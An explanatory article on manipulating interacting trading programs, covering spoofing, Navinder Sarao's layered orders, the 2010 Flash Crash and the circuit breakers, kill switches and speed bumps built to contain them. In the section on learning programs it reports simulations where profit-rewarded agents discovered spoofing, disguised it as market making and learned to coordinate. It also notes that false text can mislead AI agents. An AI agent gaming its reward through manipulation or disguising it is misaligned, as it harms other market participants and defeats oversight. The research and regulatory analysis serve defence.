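# Deliberate manipulation of interacting automated agents, and the halts, kill switches and speed bumps meant to contain it

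## Order books, trading programs and three kinds of brake

A trading program is software that places, changes and cancels orders by rule, without a person approving each one. Each program on an exchange responds to prices and orders that other programs produce. Anyone who knows how a program responds can trigger that response on purpose, and it may then trigger responses from other programs. Some traders have made money this way, and courts have punished some of them. Exchanges and regulators have built brakes that halt a whole market, stop one firm's program or slow incoming orders.

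AI agents are exposed in the same way. These are systems built on a language model that pursue a task by taking actions such as placing orders or sending messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists feedback loops between adapting systems among the risks of letting many advanced agents interact. According to the paper, groups of such agents already traded financial assets, though these groups were still fairly rare. Older, rule-bound programs have traded in financial markets for decades, and much of what people know about manipulating or stopping interacting programs comes from those markets.

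### The order book

An order book is the list of unfilled buy and sell orders at each price, which other traders can see. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, put the share of the world's financial markets that use one at more than half. An invented book for a cheap stock might look like this:

| Price | Shares for sale | Shares buyers want |
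|---|---|---|
| $10.03 | 700 | |
| $10.02 | 400 | |
| $10.01 | 200 | |
| $10.00 | | 600 |
| $9.99 | | 500 |

The best ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, here $10.01. The best bid is the highest price at which anyone offers to buy, here $10.00. The gap between them is the spread, and depth is the number of shares waiting at a price, or across several prices. A buyer who wants 500 shares at once gets 200 at $10.01 and 300 at $10.02, which leaves $10.02 as the new best ask. The same purchase in a deeper book would not have moved the price.

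In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued the London trader Navinder Sarao. Its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes the order book for a heavily traded stock-index future. Participants could see the ten best prices on each side and the total size of the orders at each price, but they usually could not tell whether a large total was one person's order or fifty people's.

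### What the programs do and what they measure

*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, calls professional trading without computer algorithms an exception. ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any one of an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves the order before it goes out.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second, although the term has no precise legal definition (Congressional Research Service, *High-Frequency Trading*, 2014). Many quote a bid and an ask at the same time and earn the spread. Others take a large position briefly and trade out of it on a small price movement. The CFTC complaint describes most high-frequency day traders this way.

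Execution algorithms carry out trades that someone has already decided to make. A pension fund that sold a million shares all at once would use up the waiting buy orders, so it gives the order to a program that splits it into small pieces. One common type of program spreads the pieces evenly over time, and another sells in proportion to the volume everyone else is trading. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes these programs from the ones that decide what to buy or sell. Execution programs can still do harm, because one that follows volume sells faster when others trade faster, whatever their reason.

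Both sorts of program can make use of the balance between buy and sell orders. The usual measure compares the number of shares at the best bid with the number at the best ask:

$$I = \frac{\text{shares at best bid} - \text{shares at best ask}}{\text{shares at best bid} + \text{shares at best ask}}$$

In the book above this is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200), or 0.5. It should help predict the next price move. If orders arrive and disappear at similar rates on both sides, the shorter queue tends to run out first, and the price then moves in that direction, as *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk* (2016) explains. Here the 200 shares for sale will probably run out before the 600 shares bid for, and the price would then rise.

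Gould and Bonart tested this on ten Nasdaq stocks over the 252 trading days of 2014. They sampled 100 price changes per stock per day, measured the imbalance at a random moment before each one, and fitted a curve for the chance that the price would rise. At an imbalance of 0.5, the fitted curves give a chance of about 78% for Microsoft and 57% for Google. The signal was strong for low-priced stocks, for which one cent is a meaningful step, and weak for expensive ones.

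*Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) found that even when the imbalance is strong, the expected price move is typically well below the spread, so a trader who bought at the ask and sold at the bid would lose on average. The imbalance is more useful for timing, for instance to an execution algorithm that has to buy anyway and must choose between buying now and waiting. When the imbalance is strong, participants time their trades to get ahead of the move they expect. Anyone can alter the imbalance by placing an order, and so can influence what many programs do next.

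### False orders, false news and real trades

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which banned it in the US, defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Layering is spoofing with several large orders at successive prices. According to *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025), the trader cancels or modifies these orders once the market has reacted.

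Suppose a trader places orders in the invented book to sell 15,000 shares, spread over $10.03, $10.04 and $10.05, without intending to sell them. The visible sell orders rise from 1,300 shares to 16,300, against 1,100 on the buy side. Gould and Bonart's measure would not change, because it counts only the orders at the best bid and the best ask. A program that adds up the orders at every visible price would register heavy selling pressure. The CFTC's case against Sarao concerned layered orders like these, which sat several prices away from the best ask and so were unlikely to trade.

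In the order book, a spoof looks the same as an honest order that its owner later withdraws, and traders withdraw honest orders all the time. When the CFTC was working out how to apply the ban, the futures industry pointed out that traders sometimes enter a larger order than they need, to be sure of covering a risk, and cancel the rest. The industry wanted the regulator to have to prove an intent to manipulate. The CFTC refused in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), but it accepted that recklessness is not enough and that cancelling in a good-faith attempt to trade is lawful. It must show that, when placing the order, the trader already intended to cancel it, and it infers this from the market context and the trader's pattern of orders and fills. A single instance can be enough, and an order that traded in part can still be a spoof.

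Manipulators can also mislead trading programs with false news. Some programs trade on headlines, so a fabricated headline can make them sell without the manipulator placing any orders. The exchange then receives only genuine orders from misinformed people and programs. AI agents routinely take in text, which gives manipulators considerably more opportunity to mislead them this way.

A trader can also set off other people's programs without any deception. Many positions carry an automatic rule. A stop-loss order sells once the price falls to a set level, and a liquidation closes a borrower's position when the collateral is no longer enough to cover it. Someone can trigger these rules by trading heavily enough to push the price to the required level. Because the orders and trades are real, this costs more than spoofing, and a ban on placing orders one means to cancel does not apply.

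### A cascade in one line of arithmetic

A cascade is a chain in which each agent's reaction becomes the signal that sets off the next. A toy model helps here; it is an illustration and does not estimate any real market. The price first falls by s per cent. Every 1% fall triggers automatic selling that lowers the price by a further k per cent. The first fall then causes one of ks, which causes one of k²s, and so on:

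$$s + ks + k^2s + \dots = \frac{s}{1-k} \qquad (k < 1)$$

Take a first fall of 2%. If k is 0.5, the successive falls are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the price ends 4% down. If k is 0.9 they are 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, and it ends 20% down. At k = 1 each reaction is as large as the fall that caused it, and the sum has no limit; above 1 each reaction is larger than the last. (A real price stops at zero, and usually long before, because sellers run out or buyers turn up. The model contains neither.)

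When k is 0.9, a manipulator who pays for or fakes the first 2% of a fall gets the other 18 percentage points from other people's programs. The final fall is also sensitive to k near 1, so raising k from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it to 40%. The value of k changes with how much the programs sell for each 1% fall and how far each share sold lowers the price, so it rises when the order book loses depth, as it did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010.

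A brake can act on the trigger, on k, or on the loop itself. If the first fall is 2% and k is 0.9, the price eventually falls 20%. Halving the first fall to 1% reduces the final fall to 10%, and so does lowering k to 0.8. A halt interrupts the loop, and its value depends mostly on what people do while it lasts. With the original 2% fall and k at 0.9, the cumulative fall goes 2%, 3.8%, 5.4%, 6.9%, 8.2%, so a halt set at 7% comes on the fifth step, with nearly 12 points of decline still to come. If nothing changes during the halt, those 12 points arrive after the reopening. If enough buyers come back to bring k down to 0.5, the price loses only another 1.3 points and ends about 9.5% down.

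### Circuit breaker, kill switch, speed bump

| Brake | Whom it stops | Who applies it | On what signal | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker, whole market | Everyone | The exchanges together | A large one-day fall in a share index | Minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Circuit breaker, single stock | Everyone trading that stock | The exchanges | A price stuck at the edge of its band | Minutes |
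| Kill switch | One participant | The participant or the trading venue | A malfunction, a suspension or someone's judgement | Until someone allows the program to trade again |
| Speed bump | Everyone whose orders it covers, briefly | The trading venue | None; it is always on | A small fraction of a second per order |

A circuit breaker, also called a trading halt, is a rule that stops trading for everyone when a price moves too far or too fast. (The term also names a software pattern that cuts off calls to a failing service and a technique for training AI models to break off harmful output.) American circuit breakers go back to the crash of October 1987, when falling prices frightened traders into selling, which pushed prices down further. According to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, the first version, in 1988, stopped trading for an hour after a 250-point fall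 in the Dow Jones index and for two hours after a 400-point fall.

The current thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20% in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's explainer *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. A fall of 7 or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, but only if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

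Single stocks have a separate rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps the price within a moving band around its average over the preceding five minutes. The band is 5, 10 or 20% either way for all but the cheapest stocks. In the last 25 minutes of the day, it doubles for stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 (indexes of large companies), some exchange-traded products, and other stocks priced at $3 or less. If the price reaches the edge of the band and does not come back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. Because the band follows the price, a sudden move triggers a pause but a steady slide may not. The market-wide rule is based on the fall from the previous day's close, so a slow slide can trigger it too, but only if the whole index falls.

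A kill switch stops one participant's program and cancels its open orders. The EU's rules for trading firms, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, require a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses, and to know which algorithm sent each one. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to have their own kill switch, for use when, for example, a member's systems fail and it cannot delete its own orders. Neither switch undoes a completed trade, so a firm that stops its program still owns whatever the program bought.

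In the toy model, a kill switch removes the trigger if someone uses it in time on the firm causing the first fall. If the firm is only one of many that react, the switch lowers k. Even a small drop in k can make the final fall much smaller. Stopping a firm that supplies a tenth of the triggered selling lowers k from 0.9 to 0.81, which reduces the final fall from 20% to about 10.5%.

A speed bump is a short delay that a venue adds to incoming orders. Exchanges and regulators have disagreed about whether to allow it. When ESMA consulted on algorithmic trading, the European exchanges' federation FESE (2021) opposed banning speed bumps in share markets unless there was evidence that they do harm. The toy model gives no reason to expect a uniform delay to help much by itself, because s/(1 − k) does not depend on timing, so each round of selling comes later but is just as large. The delay has to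 give someone time to do something useful, as when the venue updates its own prices before a faster trader's order arrives.

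## Navinder Sarao's false sell orders, 2009 to 2015

Navinder Sarao traded from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. He traded the E-mini S&P 500, a stock-index future worth $50 times the S&P 500 index per contract. Its price moves in steps of a quarter of an index point, each worth $12.50 per contract. Most of what the public knows about his method comes from the CFTC's 2015 complaint, whose allegations he admitted in 2016.

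### Orders built to avoid trading

Until June 2009, Sarao placed his orders through an ordinary commercial trading platform. That month he emailed his broker for help programming a function that would cancel an order if the market price came close to it. He then sent the platform's maker a longer list of requests, asking to be able to enter several orders at different prices with one click and to withdraw the rest of a large order as soon as a small piece of it traded. In November he thanked the company and described the resulting program, which always kept offers "3, 4, 5 and 6 prices away from the best offer".

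The emails were evidence of his intent, because a trader who wants to sell has little use for a function that withdraws his offer when a buyer gets close.

The finished program placed four to six very large sell orders, one price step apart, with the nearest at least three steps above the best ask. When the price moved, the program moved all of them with it. The orders stayed visible, but a buyer could reach them only after buying everything offered at lower prices. Sarao usually left the program on for less than six minutes, cancelled the orders, let the price recover for two or three minutes and started again.

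The CFTC analysed 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014 in detail and compared his layered orders with everyone else's:

| | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average number of changes per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without trading | Over 99% | Under 49%, for orders of similar size |

The cancellation figures are the strongest evidence because they compare Sarao's large orders with other traders' large orders. In this market, other traders' large orders were at least partly filled more than half the time, although in some markets most large orders are cancelled. On many occasions Sarao's orders made up about 20% of all sell orders in the book, and at times 40%.

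According to the complaint, many participants compare the total number of buy and sell orders and expect the price to fall if sellers heavily outnumber buyers. Many also use "automated trading systems that analyze the market for these types of order imbalances". Sarao only needed many of these programs to sell in response to a large number of sell orders, so he did not have to know whose they were or how each one worked.

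He also placed false orders by hand. Some were sell orders for 188 or 289 contracts, which he mostly used to reinforce the layering program and usually cancelled within two seconds. Others were for 2,000 contracts, typically at the best bid or best ask, where they ran a real risk of trading. On 3 March 2014 he bid for 2,000 contracts at 1839.25 and almost immediately offered 169 for sale one step higher. Buyers took 20 of the 169, and he cancelled the bid less than a second after placing the offer. Four seconds after the first bid he placed another for 2,000, sold the remaining 149 within a millisecond, and cancelled the second bid. Unlike the layered orders, these bids changed the simple imbalance measure that Gould and Bonart tested.

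### 4 May 2010

At 11:00:36 that morning, Chicago time, the best ask was 1172.50. Sarao's program placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at 1173.25, 1173.50, 1173.75 and 1174.00, all within two thousandths of a second. Together they were worth more than $140 million. Over the next twelve minutes the program changed each order 152 times to keep it at least three price steps above the best ask. It then cancelled all four orders before any of the 2,400 contracts had traded.

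Sarao switched the program on 31 times that day, for a total of three hours and twenty minutes. It placed and cancelled 141 orders covering 83,900 contracts and made 12,693 changes to them.

He made his money through genuine orders. While the false orders were in the book, he typically sold large numbers of contracts and bought them back at a lower price. After cancelling the false orders, he bought contracts and sold them as the price recovered. If the price fell by two steps and then rose by two, he could earn $25 a contract each way. In one forty-minute period on 4 May, he went from owning more than 2,000 contracts to a short position of more than 1,500, which would gain if the price fell. He reversed his position like this several times and ended the day with no position.

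Over the day he bought 65,015 contracts, sold the same number and made $876,823, or $13.49 for each contract bought and sold. That is barely more than one price step, so the method depended on trading a very large volume on very small price movements.

This also kept him from triggering a circuit breaker. One step was about 0.02% of the price, and today's market-wide halts begin at a fall of 7%. A broker or the exchange could have cut him off with a kill switch, and his activity was conspicuous because he accounted for about 60% of all changes to sell orders that day, measured by volume. But he kept trading through four successive brokers and was still active in April 2015.

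### Arrest, plea and sentence

British police arrested Sarao on 21 April 2015 at the request of the US Department of Justice. The CFTC (2015) announced its own case the same day, four days after a judge froze his assets. He fought extradition for about a year, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and pleaded guilty in Chicago on 9 November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016) reported that he was the second person convicted under the 2010 ban on spoofing, after Michael Coscia.

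The consent order that settled the CFTC's case banned Sarao from trading for life and required him to give up $12,871,587 in profits and pay a penalty of twice that amount, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The order found that he had manipulated the price on at least 12 days and attempted to do so tens of thousands of times. One of the 12 days was 6 May 2010, though it is disputed whether his orders helped cause that day's crash. The order dates his spoofing offences only from 16 July 2011, when the ban on spoofing took effect, so his trading on 4 May 2010 counted as price manipulation.

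According to the complaint, Sarao made about $40 million trading the E-mini from 2010 to 2015, including any profit he earned honestly. He had to give up roughly a third of that, which is a better estimate of what he made from the false orders.

On 28 January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced Sarao to time served and a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). The time served was the four months he had spent in a London jail after his arrest. Prosecutors had brought 22 counts, with a combined maximum of 380 years, but they asked the judge not to send him back to prison. They cited his diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome, his prompt admission and his help in other spoofing investigations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). A probation officer warned the court that US authorities might not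 be able to enforce home confinement in Britain.

### Why false orders work on traders that learn

If false orders can mislead anyone who reads the order book, traders might stop reading it. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman built a simulated market to study spoofing. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) used a fuller version, in a paper with the same main title, to test whether traders would stop reading the order book.

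In the simulation, 28 or 65 traders buy and sell one asset. Its true value fluctuates around a fixed average, and each trader gets only occasional, imprecise readings of it. Traders also have private reasons to want more or less of the asset, so they can gain by trading with one another. Some of them, the "zero intelligence" traders, set their prices from their own readings and private values and ignore the order book. The others use a method called heuristic belief learning, which estimates from recent orders how likely an order at each price is to trade. For a buyer considering price P, the estimate is

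$$f(P) = \frac{F(P)}{F(P) + U(P)}$$

F(P) counts the orders that suggest a bid at P would succeed, which are the buy orders at P or less that traded and all sell orders at P or less. U(P) counts the buy orders at P or more that failed to trade. The buyer then chooses the price P that maximizes (v − P) × f(P), where v is what the asset is worth to that buyer, (v − P) is the gain from a trade, and f(P) is the estimated probability of that trade.

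In an invented example, v is 106. At a price of 100, the buyer has six pieces of evidence for success and four against, so f is 0.6 and the expected gain is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6. At 102, the count is eight to two, so f is 0.8 and the expected gain is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The buyer bids 100 because the expected gain is higher there. A spoofer then adds false buy orders at 100, which count as ten more failures at that price. This lowers f to 6/20, or 0.3, and the expected gain to 1.8. Nothing changes at 102, because the false orders offered less than that. The buyer therefore bids 102, and the price tends to rise even though the false orders never trade.

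The simulated spoofer pushes the price up by keeping a false buy order for 200 units one step below the best bid for most of the session. Sarao's layering pushed the price down with false sell orders.

Wang and colleagues first ran the market without a spoofer, under nine combinations of price volatility and information quality. They let traders choose among 11 strategies and searched for stable mixes, in which no trader would do better by switching strategies. With two exceptions, at least some traders chose to learn from the order book. Markets with learners generally produced larger total gains from trade, and their prices stayed closer to the asset's true value.

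The researchers then added the spoofer and held everyone's strategy fixed. Prices rose in every market, and rose more in the smaller ones, where traders had less genuine information to counter the false orders. When learners outnumbered the other traders, the distortion tended to grow during the session in a mild cascade, because each learner's higher bid became evidence for the next learner. Zero-intelligence traders reduced this effect by continuing to price from their own readings.

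In the 28-trader markets, the learners together lost an average of 184 units of gain, while the other traders gained 19. In the 65-trader markets, the learners lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net loss in both cases was under 1% of the largest possible gains from trade. Spoofing added little to the spoofer's profit. In a separate test, the spoofer bought one unit, spoofed for a while and then sold. It made an average of 206.1 in the smaller markets, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without spoofing.

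When Wang and colleagues let traders change strategy in response to the spoofer, fewer traders learned from the order book, but in most markets some still did. Total gains were usually lower than without spoofing but higher than in markets where no one used the order book. Reading the book therefore remained worthwhile despite the false orders, so a spoofer would still have traders to mislead.

The sizes of these effects should not be applied to Sarao's market. The simulated order book held an average of only 12 or 30 units on each side before the spoofer added 200, whereas Sarao's orders often made up about a fifth of the sell side. The simulated spoofer could also react instantly, so its false orders never traded by accident.

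Evidence from a real market suggests that false orders need not be near the best price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* used a neural network trained on bitcoin and ether orders at the exchange Coinbase to predict the price one second ahead. Large orders close to the best price changed the prediction most, but large sell orders for bitcoin still had a measurable effect up to 0.1% away. Sarao's nearest order on 4 May was about 0.06% above the best ask. An order placed closer has more influence but is more likely to trade, so a spoofer has to compromise. The network's predictions also suggested that large bitcoin orders could shift the price of ether, so someone could place the false order in one market and profit in the other.

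By the same paper's estimate, 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market, whether or not the people who placed them were trying to deceive anyone.

### What the defences cost

Some economists have proposed deterring false orders by charging a fee for cancellations. Honest traders would have to pay it too, and cancelling is common. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq were cancelled. Critics argue that the fee would discourage the firms that keep bids and offers in the market, and could slow the recovery from a crash.

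Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, proposed hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book. A spoofer would then have to place false orders further from the best prices to make them visible, and would know less about how close those orders were to trading. The 2021 paper tested this with one, two and four hidden prices. The distortion shrank considerably, and in some markets the spoofer did better by not spoofing.

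Hiding prices also takes information away from traders who learn from the order book. In markets with low or moderate volatility, traders still came out ahead when the exchange hid one or two prices. In the most volatile market, hiding even one left them worse off, because orders were out of date by the time they became visible. With four hidden, far fewer traders chose to learn from the book in some markets. The spoofer could also send small test orders to find the hidden prices, but the effort and the unwanted trades generally cost it more than it gained.

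This defence works better against the simulated spoofer, who places orders right behind the best price, than it would have against Sarao in the E-mini. His orders started three steps above the best ask, so hiding the best two prices would have left them visible. It would also have hidden some of the genuine orders that other traders could have compared them with.

Traders can also protect themselves. Wang and colleagues let learners ignore orders at one chosen price level. Most of the useful information was at the best bid and ask, so learners lost little by ignoring the second or third level, and ignoring the level that held the false orders removed most of the damage. Spoofers could move their orders elsewhere, but orders further from the best price had less effect. Learners also earned more, with or without a spoofer, when they bid slightly more or asked slightly less than their estimates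 suggested, but this did not make them harder to mislead. Learners that used both methods earned more and lost little to spoofing.

A deeper market also limits spoofing. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell, and varied how closely its orders clustered around the asset's value. Spoofing earned much less and did less harm when those orders were dense and close to that value. Yet the E-mini was among the most liquid futures in the world when Sarao spoofed it. Its depth seems to have raised the scale he needed, to hundreds of contracts per false order and tens of thousands of real trades a day, without making the method unprofitable.

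### Programs that learn to manipulate

Sarao had to work out his method and ask a programmer to build it. Gu and colleagues left part of that work to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They fixed the size and position of the false order, and the program learned only the price of its genuine sell order. It earned more than the earlier hand-written spoofer.

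Other researchers have simulated trading programs without instructing them to spoof. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel limit orders. In another simulation, a model that generated orders learned to spoof and to make the spoofing resemble legitimate market making.

García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, modelled when manipulation is a market maker's best strategy. The market maker posts orders at the best bid and ask, and its reward is expected wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position. None of its available actions is manipulative in itself. But a large sell order makes other traders hurry to sell, which raises the chance that the market maker's own buy order will trade. A program that optimises this reward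 can therefore learn to post a large sell order to help it buy. The smaller the penalty for holding a position, the more often manipulation is the best strategy.

García Arenas checked the conditions against order data for Nasdaq shares, including Apple and Microsoft, and concluded that learning algorithms would manipulate those order books. When two market makers used such algorithms, the programs could learn to coordinate. He did not run a program on the live exchange, and the calculation assumes that other traders would keep reacting to the book as they did in the data. The simulations by Wang and colleagues suggest that some, but not all, would stop reacting to it.

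A firm running such a program might have no evidence of intent like Sarao's emails, because nobody would have asked for orders designed not to execute. EU rules partly avoid this problem by requiring firms to test whether their algorithms behave in unintended ways, and García Arenas offers his conditions as one such test.

Some learned manipulation involves no false orders. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market in which large trades move the price only slightly more than small ones. With their settings, an order ten times as large has about 1.26 times the lasting effect. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell everything in a few large orders that push it down by less. This is profitable if the gain exceeds the extra cost of trading in large blocks.

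The learning program was not told this rule and had to find the pattern from experience. At moderate volatility, it found profitable strategies and beat a conventional method that started with the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from limited data. The conventional method did better when prices were very calm, and neither found a way to profit when prices were very volatile. A ban on spoofing would not cover this scheme, just as it would not cover real trades that set off other people's stop-loss orders.

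## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 and the five-second halt

On 6 May 2010, two days after Sarao's session, the E-mini fell 6.4% in under fourteen minutes and regained nearly all of the loss in the next twenty-one. US shares also fell and recovered, and no news explained either movement. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It was published on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. A day later CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, published a reply.

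*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) uses confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade. The staff report drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two sources are not independent. All times below are Eastern.

### From 2:32 to 2:45 p.m.

Prices had been falling all day, and the order book was thinning. At 2:32, with the E-mini at 1127.75, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was hedging against a fall in shares it owned. Its execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the order was filled.

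Only two single-day sales of equal or larger size had occurred in the preceding twelve months, one of them by the same company. In that earlier sale, the company combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

High-frequency traders, market makers and long-term buyers bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought these E-mini contracts and sold either the shares in the S&P 500 or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the index. This moved some of the selling into the stock market.

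Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed accounts that traded mostly in one direction over the day as "fundamental" sellers or buyers. In the thirteen minutes of the fall, the fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, about 15 times as many as in the same minutes of the previous three days. The fundamental buyers bought about 50,000, ten times their usual number. That left some 30,000 contracts for traders who did not plan to keep them.

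The 16 accounts classed as high-frequency traders could not absorb that many contracts, because together they rarely held more than 3,000. They bought during the first minutes of the fall, then sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the bottom, competing with the fund for the few remaining buyers. They also traded heavily among themselves. According to the staff report, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

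### How selling by volume fed on itself

A program that follows volume trades faster when trading is heavy, on the assumption that the market can absorb more. On 6 May, much of the volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* calls this the "hot potato" effect and concludes that it sped up the fund's selling, which probably pushed the price down further.

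Volume figures from CME Group show how much the 9% rule would have demanded:

| Five minutes starting at | Contracts traded | 9% of that volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | 73,880 | 6,649 |
| 2:35 | 161,723 | 14,555 |
| 2:40 | 247,653 | 22,289 |
| 2:45 | 276,094 | 24,848 |

The program would have needed about 56 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts at the pace in the first row, and 17 minutes at the pace in the third. It had sold about 35,000 by 2:45, somewhat fewer than the table implies, partly because it started at 2:32 and its pace lagged the rising volume by a minute.

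A little algebra shows the loop. Suppose the program sells S contracts in a minute, each of which changes hands m times in all, while everyone else's unrelated trading comes to B contracts. In the next minute the program sells

$$S_{\text{next}} = 0.09\,(B + mS)$$

If B and m stay the same, its sales settle at

$$S = \frac{0.09B}{1 - 0.09m} \qquad (0.09m < 1)$$

Here 0.09m plays the same role as k in the earlier model of a cascade. If B is 14,000 and each contract changes hands once (m = 1), the program settles at selling about 1,400 contracts a minute. That rate rises to about 2,700 if each contract changes hands six times, and to 12,600 if each changes hands ten times. If m exceeds about 11, sales grow every minute until the order runs out. The real B was also rising because other people were selling, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but does not reconstruct the afternoon.

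A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell. This program was not designed to, and the falling price brought more trading, which made it sell faster. A minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would have limited this feedback loop.

### The last second and the stop logic

At 2:45:27 the price dropped from 1070 to 1062, then to 1056 within the next second. CME Group said in a speech that the last 6 points of the fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders automatically sold about 400 contracts. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, an average of roughly 500 contracts were waiting at the best bid or ask. Selling 400 would therefore not normally have used up even one price level, but this time it went through 24. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the whole book, under 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

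The next trade would have taken the price down another 6.5 points, which triggered the exchange's stop logic. Stop logic is an automatic safeguard against cascades of stop orders. It pauses a contract if the next trade would fall outside a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 points in either direction. The pause lasted five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 seconds for other contracts. During a pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The exchange then reopens the contract with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

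The five-second halt is a circuit breaker for one contract. Unlike the market-wide rule, it responds to a gap in the order book rather than the day's total fall, so the E-mini could fall more than 5% in small steps without triggering it.

Trading stopped at 2:45:28 and resumed at 2:45:33 at a price of 1056.75. The price wavered for another five seconds and then began to climb. It gained more than 40 points in three minutes and reached 1123.75 at 3:06.

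### Shares after the halt

The halt applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover, as stop-loss orders, many from small investors, met very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, report that Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Apple at one point traded at almost $100,000 a share. Such prices typically come from stub quotes, which are placeholder orders at absurd prices that nobody expects to trade. A stub quote becomes the best available price only when every serious order is gone.

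A pause in the market where the fall began was therefore not enough to protect the markets it had already reached. In its reply to the staff report, CME Group urged regulators to require uniform price limits, and stop logic or something similar, for both shares and futures. Regulators later adopted pauses for single stocks.

### Did the halt turn the price?

The timing is the best evidence that the pause stopped the fall. The price had been falling steeply for more than three minutes, and ten seconds after the pause began it was rising. Traders had not fully refilled the order book by then. According to a CFTC staff presentation reported by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, the spread quickly returned to normal after the halt, but depth stayed much lower than before.

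Selling continued after the halt. Based on figures from Kirilenko and colleagues, net selling by fundamental sellers averaged about 6,200 contracts a minute before the halt, against 3,800 of buying by fundamental buyers. In the 23 minutes after it, selling slowed by about a fifth and buying increased by about a quarter, so both averaged about 4,800. With the gap closed, the price rose even though more than half of the fund's order was still unsold when the E-mini reopened.

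A halt can bring buyers back by giving people time to notice a low price and decide it is a bargain. The auction also gathers their orders in one place, so nobody has to be the first to buy in a collapsing market. Kirilenko and colleagues recommended more use of short pauses for this reason in the 2014 version of their paper. But the low price would have attracted some buyers even without a halt, and nobody can know how much further the price would have had to fall.

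Aldrich and colleagues offer a rival explanation, based on the data traders were receiving. US exchanges report their share trades to a shared public record, the consolidated tape. As the crash began, reports of some SPY trades started reaching the tape late, and the delay grew. In a falling market, a late report shows a price that is too high, so a program reading the tape would have received conflicting prices. A program designed to be cautious might well have stopped trading until the prices no longer conflicted.

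When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules at the time required the trades to be labelled late. Programs could then tell old prices from new ones, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. On this reading, buyers came back because of the label, which appeared shortly after the halt.

Aldrich and colleagues call this "preliminary and tenuous". The delays may have been only a symptom of frantic trading. Even if they did drive traders away, the halt may have allowed the reporting to catch up, in which case the recovery needed both the halt and the end of the delays. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which data feeds the trading firms used and what made their programs withdraw, and that information is not public.

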